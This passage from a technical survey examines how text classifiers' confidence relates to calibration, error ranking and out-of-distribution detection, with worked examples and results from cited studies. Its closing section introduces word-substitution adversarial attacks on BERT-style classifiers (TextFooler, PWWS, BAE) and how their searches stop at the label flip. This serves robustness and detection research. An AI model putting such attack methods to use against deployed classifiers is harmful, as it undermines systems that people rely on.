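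If researchers also keep only the clean texts that the classifier labels correctly, clean accuracy is 1 and the clean gap is 0.92 − 1 = −0.08. Accuracy then falls from 1 to 0 by construction, so the rise in the gap is exactly one minus the drop in confidence, and reporting both adds no information.

The confidence drop on successful attacks is 0.22 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.02 for C. B's large drop alone does not show that its uncertainty is useful, because a fourth model could show the same drop by giving every altered input a confidence of 0.50, whether its prediction was right or wrong. That model's error-ranking AUROC on altered text would be 0.5, against 1.0 for B. The AUROC is undefined on successful attacks alone, and no analysis of only those texts can distinguish the two models.

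### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can separate the two properties that a calibration gap confuses. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, use a version that looks only at the predicted class. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $s$ and $r$, where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The version that sums over all classes gives different values.)

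Take all the predictions with the same confidence $s$, and let $a(s)$ be the share of them that are right. Within this group, the mean squared difference is a squared bias plus a variance:

$$(s - a(s))^2 + a(s)\,(1 - a(s))$$

Averaging over all groups, with $\bar a$ for the overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(s-a(s))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{E\bigl[(a(s)-\bar a)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

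The calibration term is zero when accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and higher is better. The last term depends only on how often the classifier is right. Fisch and colleagues combine the last two terms into one they call sharpness, and trace the split to Murphy (1973).

| Altered inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
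| Calibration term | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The total ranks the models correctly, with B best and C worst. A has the smallest calibration error but no resolution. C has as much resolution as B, because its confidence shows whether it is right once we know that it is more confident when it is wrong. Learning this requires labelled examples of altered text.

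### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each confidence $s$ with a new value $\phi(s)$. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, $s \ge \tau$ exactly when $\phi(s) \ge \phi(\tau)$, so an operator who keeps the most confident half of the answers keeps the same half as before. The error-ranking AUROC and the risk-coverage curve also stay the same, however much the ECE improves.

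Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, build this into a broader account of what limits a classifier that may decline to answer. They compare the accuracy of the answers it keeps with the accuracy it would have if every right answer ranked above every wrong one. At 50% coverage of the altered inputs, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy. B achieves this, A averages 50%, and C gets 0%.

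They bound this shortfall by five sources of error: ambiguous labels, a model too weak for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Recalibration with an increasing map leaves the ranking error in place. Rabanser (2025) states in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. In his paper with Papernot, he claims only that calibration has a limited impact. The weaker claim is the accurate one, for two reasons.

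One reason is that recalibration can create ties. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a map that never decreases but may be flat in places. On C's altered inputs, the best it can do is assign 0.50 to both confidence levels. That removes the calibration error and raises the error-ranking AUROC from 0 to 0.5, because everything is now tied. C's confidence no longer misleads the operator, but it also has no resolution. Ties can also make error ranking worse, and Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that histogram binning, which gives a wide range of scores the same value, consistently does so.

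The other reason is temperature. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of inputs by confidence as well as the predictions, because confidence depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between the top logit and the other one:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With two classes, a larger $\Delta$ means higher confidence at any $T$. This is not guaranteed with three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with logits (−2, −3, −3) and another with (0, −0.1, −3). At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order flips. The second input has one class with a logit close to the top and one with a logit far below it. At a high temperature, that lowest class gets less probability than either of the first input's two lower classes.

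Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This reason seems insufficient, since a swap requires only that the confidences cross somewhere between 1 and the fitted temperature, not exactly at the fitted temperature. In their example, the confidences cross at a temperature of about 1.7, and the new order holds at every higher temperature. How often swaps happen has to be measured, and their measurements do support the practical conclusion. On photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks of different sizes but left the ranking shortfall largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the shortfall most.

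They found the same pattern when Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, answered multiple-choice questions. Its confidence was the probability of the first answer token. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE without improving the ranking, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. No confidence score can remove all of the shortfall. The area between the perfect curve and the actual one was 0.018 on the quarter of questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Attacks that change a text's meaning could have a similar effect.

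The choice of data for fitting the temperature also matters. Suppose the classifier always spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three classes. Fitting on the clean inputs gives $T \approx 1.07$, which lowers clean confidence from 0.92 to the correct 0.90. It lowers A's confidence on altered inputs only from 0.70 to 0.67, leaving a calibration gap of 0.17. Fitting on the altered inputs gives $T \approx 1.77$, which lowers A's confidence on them to the correct 0.50 but also lowers clean confidence to 0.71, although clean accuracy is still 90%. No single temperature calibrates confidence on both kinds of input, and A's error-ranking AUROC on altered text is 0.5 at both of these temperatures.

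A stricter kind of calibration, multicalibration, does bear on ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. After recalibration to 0.50, A is perfectly calibrated on altered text as a whole. If its mistakes were concentrated among texts with rare words, it would still be overconfident on those and underconfident on the rest. A second model with access to the words would then predict A's errors better than A's own confidence does. Rabanser and Papernot adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues to show that a second model can gain such an advantage only if multicalibration fails. They also trained a small network on a classifier's hidden representations to predict its mistakes. On ten classes of photographs, the network added almost nothing. On 100 classes, it clearly beat both raw and temperature-scaled confidence, so the hidden representations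 contained information about errors that the confidence score left out.

The mathematics does not determine whether real classifiers under shift resemble A, B or C. The image experiments by Rabanser and Papernot are not encouraging, because ranking got worse along with accuracy. As they increased the severity of blur, noise and other corruptions, the accuracy of the kept answers fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

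### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Detection was perfect in the example because the invented numbers made it so. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that nothing in a classifier's training gives it a reason to be less confident on text from elsewhere. A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given that one of its labels applies. A detector needs the probability that $x$ came from a different source. If $p(x)$ is the density of familiar text, $q(x)$ the density of shifted text, and $\pi$ the share of traffic that is shifted, Bayes' rule gives

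$$P(\text{shifted} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

The classifier has never seen anything drawn from $q$, and its softmax output contains neither density. An input can also raise one kind of doubt without the other. A film review that praises the cast and pans the plot leaves much doubt about the label but none about the source. A glowing review of a toaster is clearly positive, but there is much doubt about its source.

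Li and colleagues show both failures, mostly with images. Photographs that contain objects from several classes are familiar but hard to label, and confidence-based scores separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. To show the other failure, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped almost entirely with its confidence on real trucks.

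Their test on text used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs. With four scores based on the logits, it also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, which is what random scores would do. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the results table gives acceptance rates of 83% to 88%, but the running text gives a figure above 92%.

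The SNLI result is strong evidence that the two kinds of doubt differ, but weaker evidence of a danger. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a background shift, and even a model with perfect probabilities need not become less certain under one. Li and colleagues don't report BART's accuracy on SNLI. If it was high, accepting those pairs was the right decision. Confident answers on QNLI are more worrying because its sentence pairs are for a different task.

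Using hidden representations instead of the output layer does not remove the problem. A network trained only to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on images of dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.54, where chance is 0.5.

Density has a different weakness. Improving a density model can make detection worse, because $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and shifted inputs follow one around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density, though −2 is far more likely to be familiar, and its detection AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero assigns lower density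 to larger inputs and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC for this example.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty is the usual remedy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, holds that detecting shifted inputs requires accurate epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues counter that epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the amount of familiar data grows, because uncertainty about the parameters does. In that limit, even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would miss shifted inputs. In their experiment, a linear classifier on fixed image features became worse at detecting shifted inputs as they gave it more training data, and its performance approached that of a single model with no parameter uncertainty.

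That argument depends on the data determining the parameters. Enough familiar data usually determines the parameters of a linear layer on fixed features. But a more flexible model could fit the same data in many ways that give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data it had. So the limiting case refutes the general claim that good epistemic uncertainty is sufficient for detection, but it doesn't show that ensembles of large networks must fail.

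### Why detection may work anyway

A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity if it correlates with that quantity. Anyone using A, B or C could set a threshold of 0.91, send all 100 altered inputs to reviewers and correct 50 mistakes, even though C is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones within that group. The one-dimensional density model has an AUROC of 0.86 despite its conceptual flaw. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but they object that some of the error is irreducible. They trained a classifier directly on examples of both familiar and shifted images, which no real detector would have, and its error was still above 5% even with features from the largest model they tried.

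Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose makers had put a class from the training data in the set that was meant to be unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the argument by Li and colleagues, but the finding also shows that a bad score does not by itself prove a fundamental limit.

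Where the hidden representations lack the relevant information, supervised training may have removed it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under an idealised objective that keeps only what the labels require, training on a single domain discards everything that identifies the domain. For example, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a network decide which disease it shows, so training need not preserve that information. Using representations from a pretrained model restored detection of out-of-distribution inputs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that frozen representations contain enough structure for strong detection without labels. Both results fit Li and colleagues' diagnosis that the problem lies in the classifier's own training. They also suggest taking the uncertainty score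 from the encoder as it was before fine-tuning.

Whether uncertainty is useful also depends on what the operator wants to catch. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies classifiers trained on noisy labels, describes how low-confidence mistakes on familiar inputs get scores similar to those of unfamiliar inputs. This overlap is a defect in a detector meant to pick out unfamiliar inputs, but it does no harm if the operator would send both to a reviewer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that people should judge a monitor by its ability to discard wrong predictions, wherever the input came from.

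One reasonable objection to ignoring an input's source altogether is that correct predictions can be lucky. As *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out, a classifier may be right on an unfamiliar input by coincidence, and one correct label doesn't make such predictions trustworthy. Lucky answers in a test set may not recur in the next batch of traffic. This is a reason to report detection and error ranking separately, but not to accept a high detection AUROC as evidence that low confidence identifies mistakes.

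### When the probabilities themselves matter

Ranking answers by uncertainty is enough for an operator who reviews a fixed share of them, but not when a decision depends on the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but the patient's doctors still need to know that the risk is 30% rather than 3%.

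Costs work the same way. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always produces the right answer, while an uncorrected mistake costs 3. Accepting an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $3(1-p)$, so the operator should accept it when $p$ is above two thirds. If the operator takes confidence at face value, the 100 altered inputs cost:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 150 | 50 | 200 |
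| After isotonic regression on labelled altered text | 100 | 50 | 100 |

A's confidence of 0.70 is just high enough that the operator accepts every prediction, including 50 mistakes. After recalibration to 0.50, the operator reviews every prediction and saves 50 units, though A's ranking is no better. Replacing A with B would save another 50. Better calibration and better ranking therefore both save money in this example. Even before any recalibration, B costs the least, despite having a higher ECE than A.

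The savings from recalibration require labelled altered text, which an operator facing a new attack won't have. The temperature fitted on clean text lowers A's confidence only to 0.67, which is still slightly above two thirds, so the cost stays at 150.

Fisch and colleagues train a second network to select which of the classifier's predictions to accept, aiming for the accepted predictions to be well calibrated, whether or not they are confident. It could accept a predicted risk of 30% if such predictions are reliable, and reject one of 95% if predictions at that level are not. Since they can't know the future shift, they train this network on many artificially perturbed versions of the original data. On image classification and lung cancer risk, it reduced one measure of calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler methods such as selecting by confidence.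 They tested it on kinds of perturbation left out of training, but they offer no guarantee for shifts unlike their perturbations.

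## Experiments with text from other sources and unseen classes

Researchers usually obtain shifted text by taking it from a different dataset or by leaving some classes out of training and including them in the test. A classifier mislabels every example from a held-out class, but its accuracy may be almost unchanged on a new dataset. A detection AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on the shifted text, which many papers don't report.

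### The maximum-probability baseline

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested small, non-pretrained networks on text from other sources and on unseen classes, using the maximum softmax probability to measure certainty. For sentiment, they trained on full-length amateur film reviews from IMDB and tested on product reviews and on snippets by professional film critics. For topics, they trained on 15 of the 20 groups in a collection of newsgroup posts and on most of the subjects in two collections of Reuters news stories, and used the remaining groups and subjects as the unseen classes.

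| Training text | Shifted text | Error-ranking AUROC, familiar text | Detection AUROC | Mean confidence, familiar mistakes | Mean confidence, shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Product reviews | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| IMDB | Critics' snippets | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
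| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The newsgroup classifier was more confident on posts from unseen groups than on posts it misclassified from familiar groups. A confidence threshold chosen from those mistakes would have let many of the unseen posts through. The high AUROCs also look less impressive when shifted text is rare. In the test with product reviews, which made up 11% of the texts, the AUPR was 0.60 despite an AUROC of 0.95.

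An early experiment suggested that a classifier's confidence is better at detecting text from a new source when that text differs more from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word's part of speech. Its confidence separated words in tweets from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.61 for words in blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

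In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining helps classifiers detect out-of-distribution text. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and ran them on newsgroup posts, image captions, sentences from a translation dataset, and sentence pairs from two entailment datasets. These datasets were built for other tasks, so "positive" or "negative" is generally not a meaningful answer. They measured the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

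Classifiers without pretraining had false positive rates close to 95%, the value for random scores. On newsgroup posts the rate was about 100%, so these classifiers were more confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews. The pretrained models, which included BERT and RoBERTa, did better than chance on all five datasets, but RoBERTa's confidence on the translation sentences still overlapped with its confidence on film reviews.

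Hendrycks and colleagues could only partly explain the advantage. Pretraining exposes a model to varied text, but the amount of text can't be the whole reason, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens and GloVe, a set of word vectors used in some of the weaker models, on about 840 billion. Detection can also work without pretraining. The 2016 IMDB classifier had none and still reached 0.95 on product reviews.

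### When the shifted answers are still right

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* is unusually informative because it reports accuracy as well as detection performance. Arora, Huang and He compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model of similar size fine-tuned on the same training text.

Confidence detected unseen classes better than perplexity did. In one experiment, training used the five most frequent topics in a collection of HuffPost news, and the other 36 were held out. Confidence detected the unseen topics with an AUROC of 0.79, and perplexity with 0.60. When training used four of 14 classes of Wikipedia text, the AUROC was 0.89 for confidence and 0.75 for perplexity.

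The results reversed when the text came from a different source but the labels kept their meaning. The table lists all twelve such dataset pairs, ordered by the change in accuracy. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews, and SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain sentence pairs for judging entailment.

| Training text | Shifted text | Change in accuracy, points | Detection AUROC, confidence | Detection AUROC, perplexity |
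|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| RTE | MNLI | +2.2 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | −1.8 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| MNLI | SNLI | −4.4 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | −6.3 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| MNLI | RTE | −8.3 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | MNLI | −12.2 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
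| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Perplexity has a higher detection AUROC than confidence in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but confidence follows accuracy much more closely. The rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the detection AUROC is 0.83 for confidence and 0.20 for perplexity. Confidence tended to fall where the classifier got worse, while perplexity mostly reflected the change in the text's source. Twelve pairs from six classifiers are a small sample, and a correlation across datasets doesn't show that confidence is lower on the individual mistakes within a dataset.

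The classifier trained on SST-2 labels 944 of 1,000 Yelp reviews correctly. If a detector flags 95% of the reviews, regardless of whether their labels are correct, it detects 950 shifted texts, which is an excellent result for shift detection. However, only about 53 of the flagged reviews are misclassified and the other 897 are correct, which is 17 false alarms for every error caught. If the 1,000 texts had come from an unseen class, all 950 flagged texts would have been misclassified. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the background changes and the model still performs well, adapting the model may be better than detecting the shift.

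Classifiers can stay confident when they are wrong. Arora and colleagues also tested classifiers on texts that other researchers had designed to expose shortcuts. One set, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words, although the first sentence doesn't entail the second. A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment will be confident and wrong on these pairs. Using confidence to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, while using perplexity gave 0.98 because the sentences follow rigid templates.

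Perplexity also failed when the added text was the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times. Its AUROC was 0.20, far worse than chance, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, which lowers the average perplexity and makes the text look more familiar than ordinary text. Neither score worked well on IMDB reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment, with AUROCs of 0.64 for confidence and 0.54 for perplexity.

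### Why some dataset pairs are easy

Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell the two datasets in each pair apart, using examples of both. Its AUROC was at least 0.997 on ten of the twelve pairs in the table. Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the source in these pairs, so a high score on them doesn't require sensitivity to meaning. On the held-out HuffPost topics, the same method reached only 0.72.

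The distance between test text and training text has a large effect even when the classifier stays the same. Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HuffPost headlines from seven topics, which average 10 words, and tested it on text from nearer and farther sources. The nearest-neighbour score in the table measures how far a text's hidden representation is from those of the closest training texts.

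| Shifted text | Mean length in words | Maximum probability | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on unseen topics | 10 | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 30 | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 10 | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Yelp reviews | 133 | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Text in other languages | 19 | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

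The nearest-neighbour score has an average AUROC of 0.947 over the six rows, but 0.80 on unseen headlines, which come from the same website as the training data and have the same length. That row is the most relevant for a news service whose editors add a new section. Adding another easy dataset to the benchmark would raise the average without improving the detector.

Length may also affect detection, since the maximum-probability AUROC was 0.966 for the long film reviews (IMDB) and 0.842 for the short ones (SST-2). Baran and colleagues think SST-2 was harder to detect because its reviews have few words. But the two sets also differ in style, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. Running the detector again on IMDB reviews cut to ten words would be a cleaner test.

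Length can affect a classifier's confidence without any change in meaning. Suppose a two-class sentiment classifier adds up one weight per word and uses the total as the difference between its logits. On irrelevant text, let the weights be independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The total over $n$ words then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{n}$. For 9 words this is 1.5, and a logit difference of that size gives a confidence of 0.82. For 225 words it is 7.5, which gives a confidence of 0.999, even though the longer text contains no more evidence about sentiment. This may partly explain why word-count classifiers trained on short film reviews were so confident on newsgroup posts. RoBERTa responded the other way in Baran and colleagues' test, where long reviews were easier to detect, so one can't assume the direction of the effect.

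A change of topic can also make a test easy. Baran and colleagues trained each classifier on newsgroup posts about one subject (computers, politics or sports) and treated posts about the other two as shifted. The maximum-probability AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.74 for headlines from unseen classes. Both tests introduce new classes, but posts about hockey and graphics cards share little vocabulary, and posts give the classifier many more words to use than headlines do.

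In the same tests, the best score depended on the type of shift. Energy beat the maximum probability on all six combinations of newsgroup subjects, but was usually slightly worse for shifts between IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. The nearest-neighbour score beat both in every one of these tests. For a classifier trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, it reached 0.975, against 0.760 for the maximum probability. Baran and colleagues don't give the accuracy on Yelp, but Arora and colleagues' IMDB classifier classified 95.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, almost the same share as on IMDB. If Baran and colleagues' classifier was similar, nearly all the additional detections would be false alarms for someone looking for errors.

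Detection scores for the same pair of datasets can differ widely between papers. Two groups fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa on SST-2 and used its confidence to detect Yelp reviews. Arora and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58, and Baran and colleagues report 0.76. Random starting points are unlikely to explain the gap, because Baran and colleagues' results varied by only about 0.02 between training runs. Arora and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and stopped when performance on held-out text no longer improved. The groups also prepared the datasets differently. A difference of a few points between methods tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

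Grading shifts by distance makes results easier to interpret. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) grades shifts as close, middle, far or gibberish. Good results on gibberish show that a detector can reject broken input, but an operator worried about a new kind of customer request needs the result for close text.

### Dropout and ensembles

The experiments so far mostly used a single pass through one network. In theory, scores based on several passes or several networks should respond more strongly to text that the training data didn't cover.

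Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, tested dropout on unseen classes by leaving one class out of training. Their motivating example was an insurance company that automatically offers car insurance to a client who asks to insure a hobby drone. They trained small convolutional networks on tweets without the neutral class, film reviews without those rated 5 out of 10, and Reuters stories without those about acquisitions. They then measured how strongly each uncertainty score correlated with whether a text belonged to the missing class.

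On the Reuters stories, the variance over ten dropout passes had almost no correlation with novelty (0.003 in absolute value). The absolute correlation was 0.57 for the entropy of the averaged prediction from the same ten passes, and 0.64 for the entropy of a single ordinary pass. In a modified network that also learned to estimate the noise in the data, dropout variance had a correlation of 0.46 with novelty, but entropy still had a stronger correlation.

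No score did well on the sentiment datasets, where the best correlations were about 0.16, perhaps partly because the missing classes lie between familiar ones. A classifier that gives a 4 to a film review rated 5 is nearly right, but the test counts the review as entirely new.

The methods ranked differently on calibration, which Van Landeghem and colleagues measured on ordinary test text with all classes present in training. Averaging ten passes through a network trained with dropout, rather than using one pass, lowered the ECE from 0.067 to 0.012 on film reviews and from 0.034 to 0.015 on Reuters stories, but raised it from 0.020 to 0.098 on tweets. The same ten passes could therefore produce well-calibrated probabilities for Reuters topics even though their variance was useless for finding the topic left out of training.

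Ensembles seem to provide a benefit that dropout does not. A larger benchmark by Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) covered six text datasets, two network architectures and 28 methods, including combinations. Van Landeghem (2024), in *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding*, reports that the best method for unseen classes and other domains was an ensemble of networks that each used a form of dropout with a learned rate. It kept this advantage even with fewer networks. A plausible reason is that networks trained from different starting points reach quite different solutions, while dropout only varies the predictions around a single solution.

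### Scarce data and three languages

In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) separately measured detection, calibration and the link between uncertainty and mistakes. They compared pretrained BERT models with LSTMs, an older type of network that they trained from scratch.

Their English task was to assign voice commands to intents, and the shifted text consisted of commands that fit none of them. A single LSTM and a BERT model called DDU both detected these commands with an AUROC of 0.88. On familiar commands, however, the LSTM had a calibration error of 0.49 and DDU had one of 0.00, measured with a variant of ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each bin. The LSTM spread its probability so thinly that 95% of it covered 144 intents on average, but it was still even less certain about unfamiliar commands. An ensemble of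 LSTMs did better than the single LSTM on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.92.

For Danish, the task was to find names in news text and then in tweets by classifying each word separately. Ulmer and colleagues could therefore also compare uncertainty with the loss on each word, using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, $\tau$ is the share of word pairs that uncertainty and loss put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is a rough substitute for error ranking, and higher is better.

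| Danish model | Accuracy, news → tweets | Calibration error, news → tweets | $\tau$, news → tweets | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.16 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.60 |
| BERT with dropout passes | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.42 → 0.17 | 0.86 |
| DDU BERT | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.25 | 0.86 |

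DDU BERT was good at recognising tweets, and its calibration barely changed on them. But its $\tau$ fell from 0.56 to 0.25, which means the share of word pairs in the right order fell from 78% to about 63%. The single LSTM couldn't tell tweets from news at all, yet its uncertainty was about as informative on tweets as on news. The LSTM might therefore be more useful for deciding which labels to check on tweets, even though BERT was better at detection and its calibration changed less.

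Several things limit this result. The test had only 109 tweets. Most words aren't names, so a model can reach high accuracy while finding few names, and the best F1 averaged over the label types was 0.33. The detection and $\tau$ columns give results for whichever uncertainty score did best on each model, which an operator couldn't know in advance. Ulmer and colleagues also computed $\tau$ for whole sentences, where it was often negative, but they explain the sign inconsistently, so the word-level figures are safer to use.

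The pattern did not hold as well in Finnish either, where the models labelled parts of speech in a treebank and then in hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. DDU BERT's $\tau$ fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on the shifted text, which was still above the LSTM's 0.19. Detection was weak for every model, and the best AUROC was 0.67.

As Ulmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 sentences, the pretrained models got better at the task and at detecting tweets, but their uncertainty on the tweets unexpectedly became less closely related to their loss. This pattern was clearest in Danish. They speculate that further fine-tuning makes a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty. They did not test this explanation, though it is compatible with the argument that training on one domain removes information the labels don't require.

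### Training a classifier to recognise missing evidence

If nothing in ordinary training rewards doubt about unfamiliar text, developers can add a reward for it. Hu and Khan do this with vacuity, their measure of missing evidence. Their network minimises

$$E_{\text{in}}[\text{classification loss}] + \beta_{\text{in}}\, E_{\text{in}}[\text{vacuity}] - \beta_{\text{out}}\, E_{\text{out}}[\text{vacuity}]$$

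The first two averages are over the training texts, and the last is over examples chosen to represent unfamiliar input. The weights $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ set how strongly training pushes vacuity down on the training texts and up on the unfamiliar examples. The network therefore learns high vacuity on unfamiliar text from these examples, and may not show it on every kind of text they leave out.

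Hu and Khan take some examples from an unrelated text dataset that is not used in the final test. They make others by changing the word vectors of training texts by a relatively large amount, in a direction that increases the classifier's loss. These altered vectors don't correspond to actual sentences, but they are closer to the training data than most unrelated text is. Random strings of words did not help. Hu and Khan suggest that such strings lack useful meaning, so the network learns little from them about real sentences on other subjects.

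They report that the method detected shifted text better than all the alternatives they tried, with both recurrent networks and pretrained transformers. The method suits text that contains no evidence for any label, such as their sentence about deep learning. Yelp reviews sent to a film-review classifier are a harder case, because they contain plenty of evidence of sentiment. If developers include such reviews among the unfamiliar examples, they train the network to assign low confidence to answers that may well be right.

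*Trust The Typical* (2026) applies the idea of unfamiliarity to safety screening by treating unsafe text as atypical. The difference between odd text and wrong answers then becomes a practical problem for chatbot users, because a harmful request in everyday language can look typical and a harmless one about an obscure hobby can look strange. A fair test therefore needs unusual but harmless requests as well as harmful ones, matched for length and topic, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising which dataset each request came from.

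## Experiments with standard word-substitution attacks

Adversarial examples are found by a search, unlike shifted text, which differs from the training data by accident. Most searches stop as soon as the predicted label changes, so the classifier's confidence in the wrong label depends on how far the last replacement moved the prediction past the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier starts with the correct label's logit 4.2 above the other, which gives a confidence of 0.985. In a long review, each replaced word might lower that difference by 0.5, so the ninth replacement changes the label, and the wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.57. In a short review, where each word matters more, each replacement might lower it by 3, so the second changes the label, with a confidence of 0.86. Low confidence should therefore be a better sign of an attack on long texts than on short ones,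 unless attackers keep searching after the label changes.

### A shared benchmark

Attacks are slow to run, so most detection studies reuse a set of adversarial examples released with *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022). One attack took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples. The benchmark covers long reviews from IMDB and Yelp, short film reviews from SST-2, and news items on four topics from AG-News. The classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network.

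The four attacks differ mainly in where they find replacement words and how strictly they check the result. TextFooler uses word vectors built for synonyms. PWWS uses WordNet, a database of synonyms, and has no similarity check. BAE masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. TF-adj is TextFooler with a much stricter similarity check, and it rarely succeeds.

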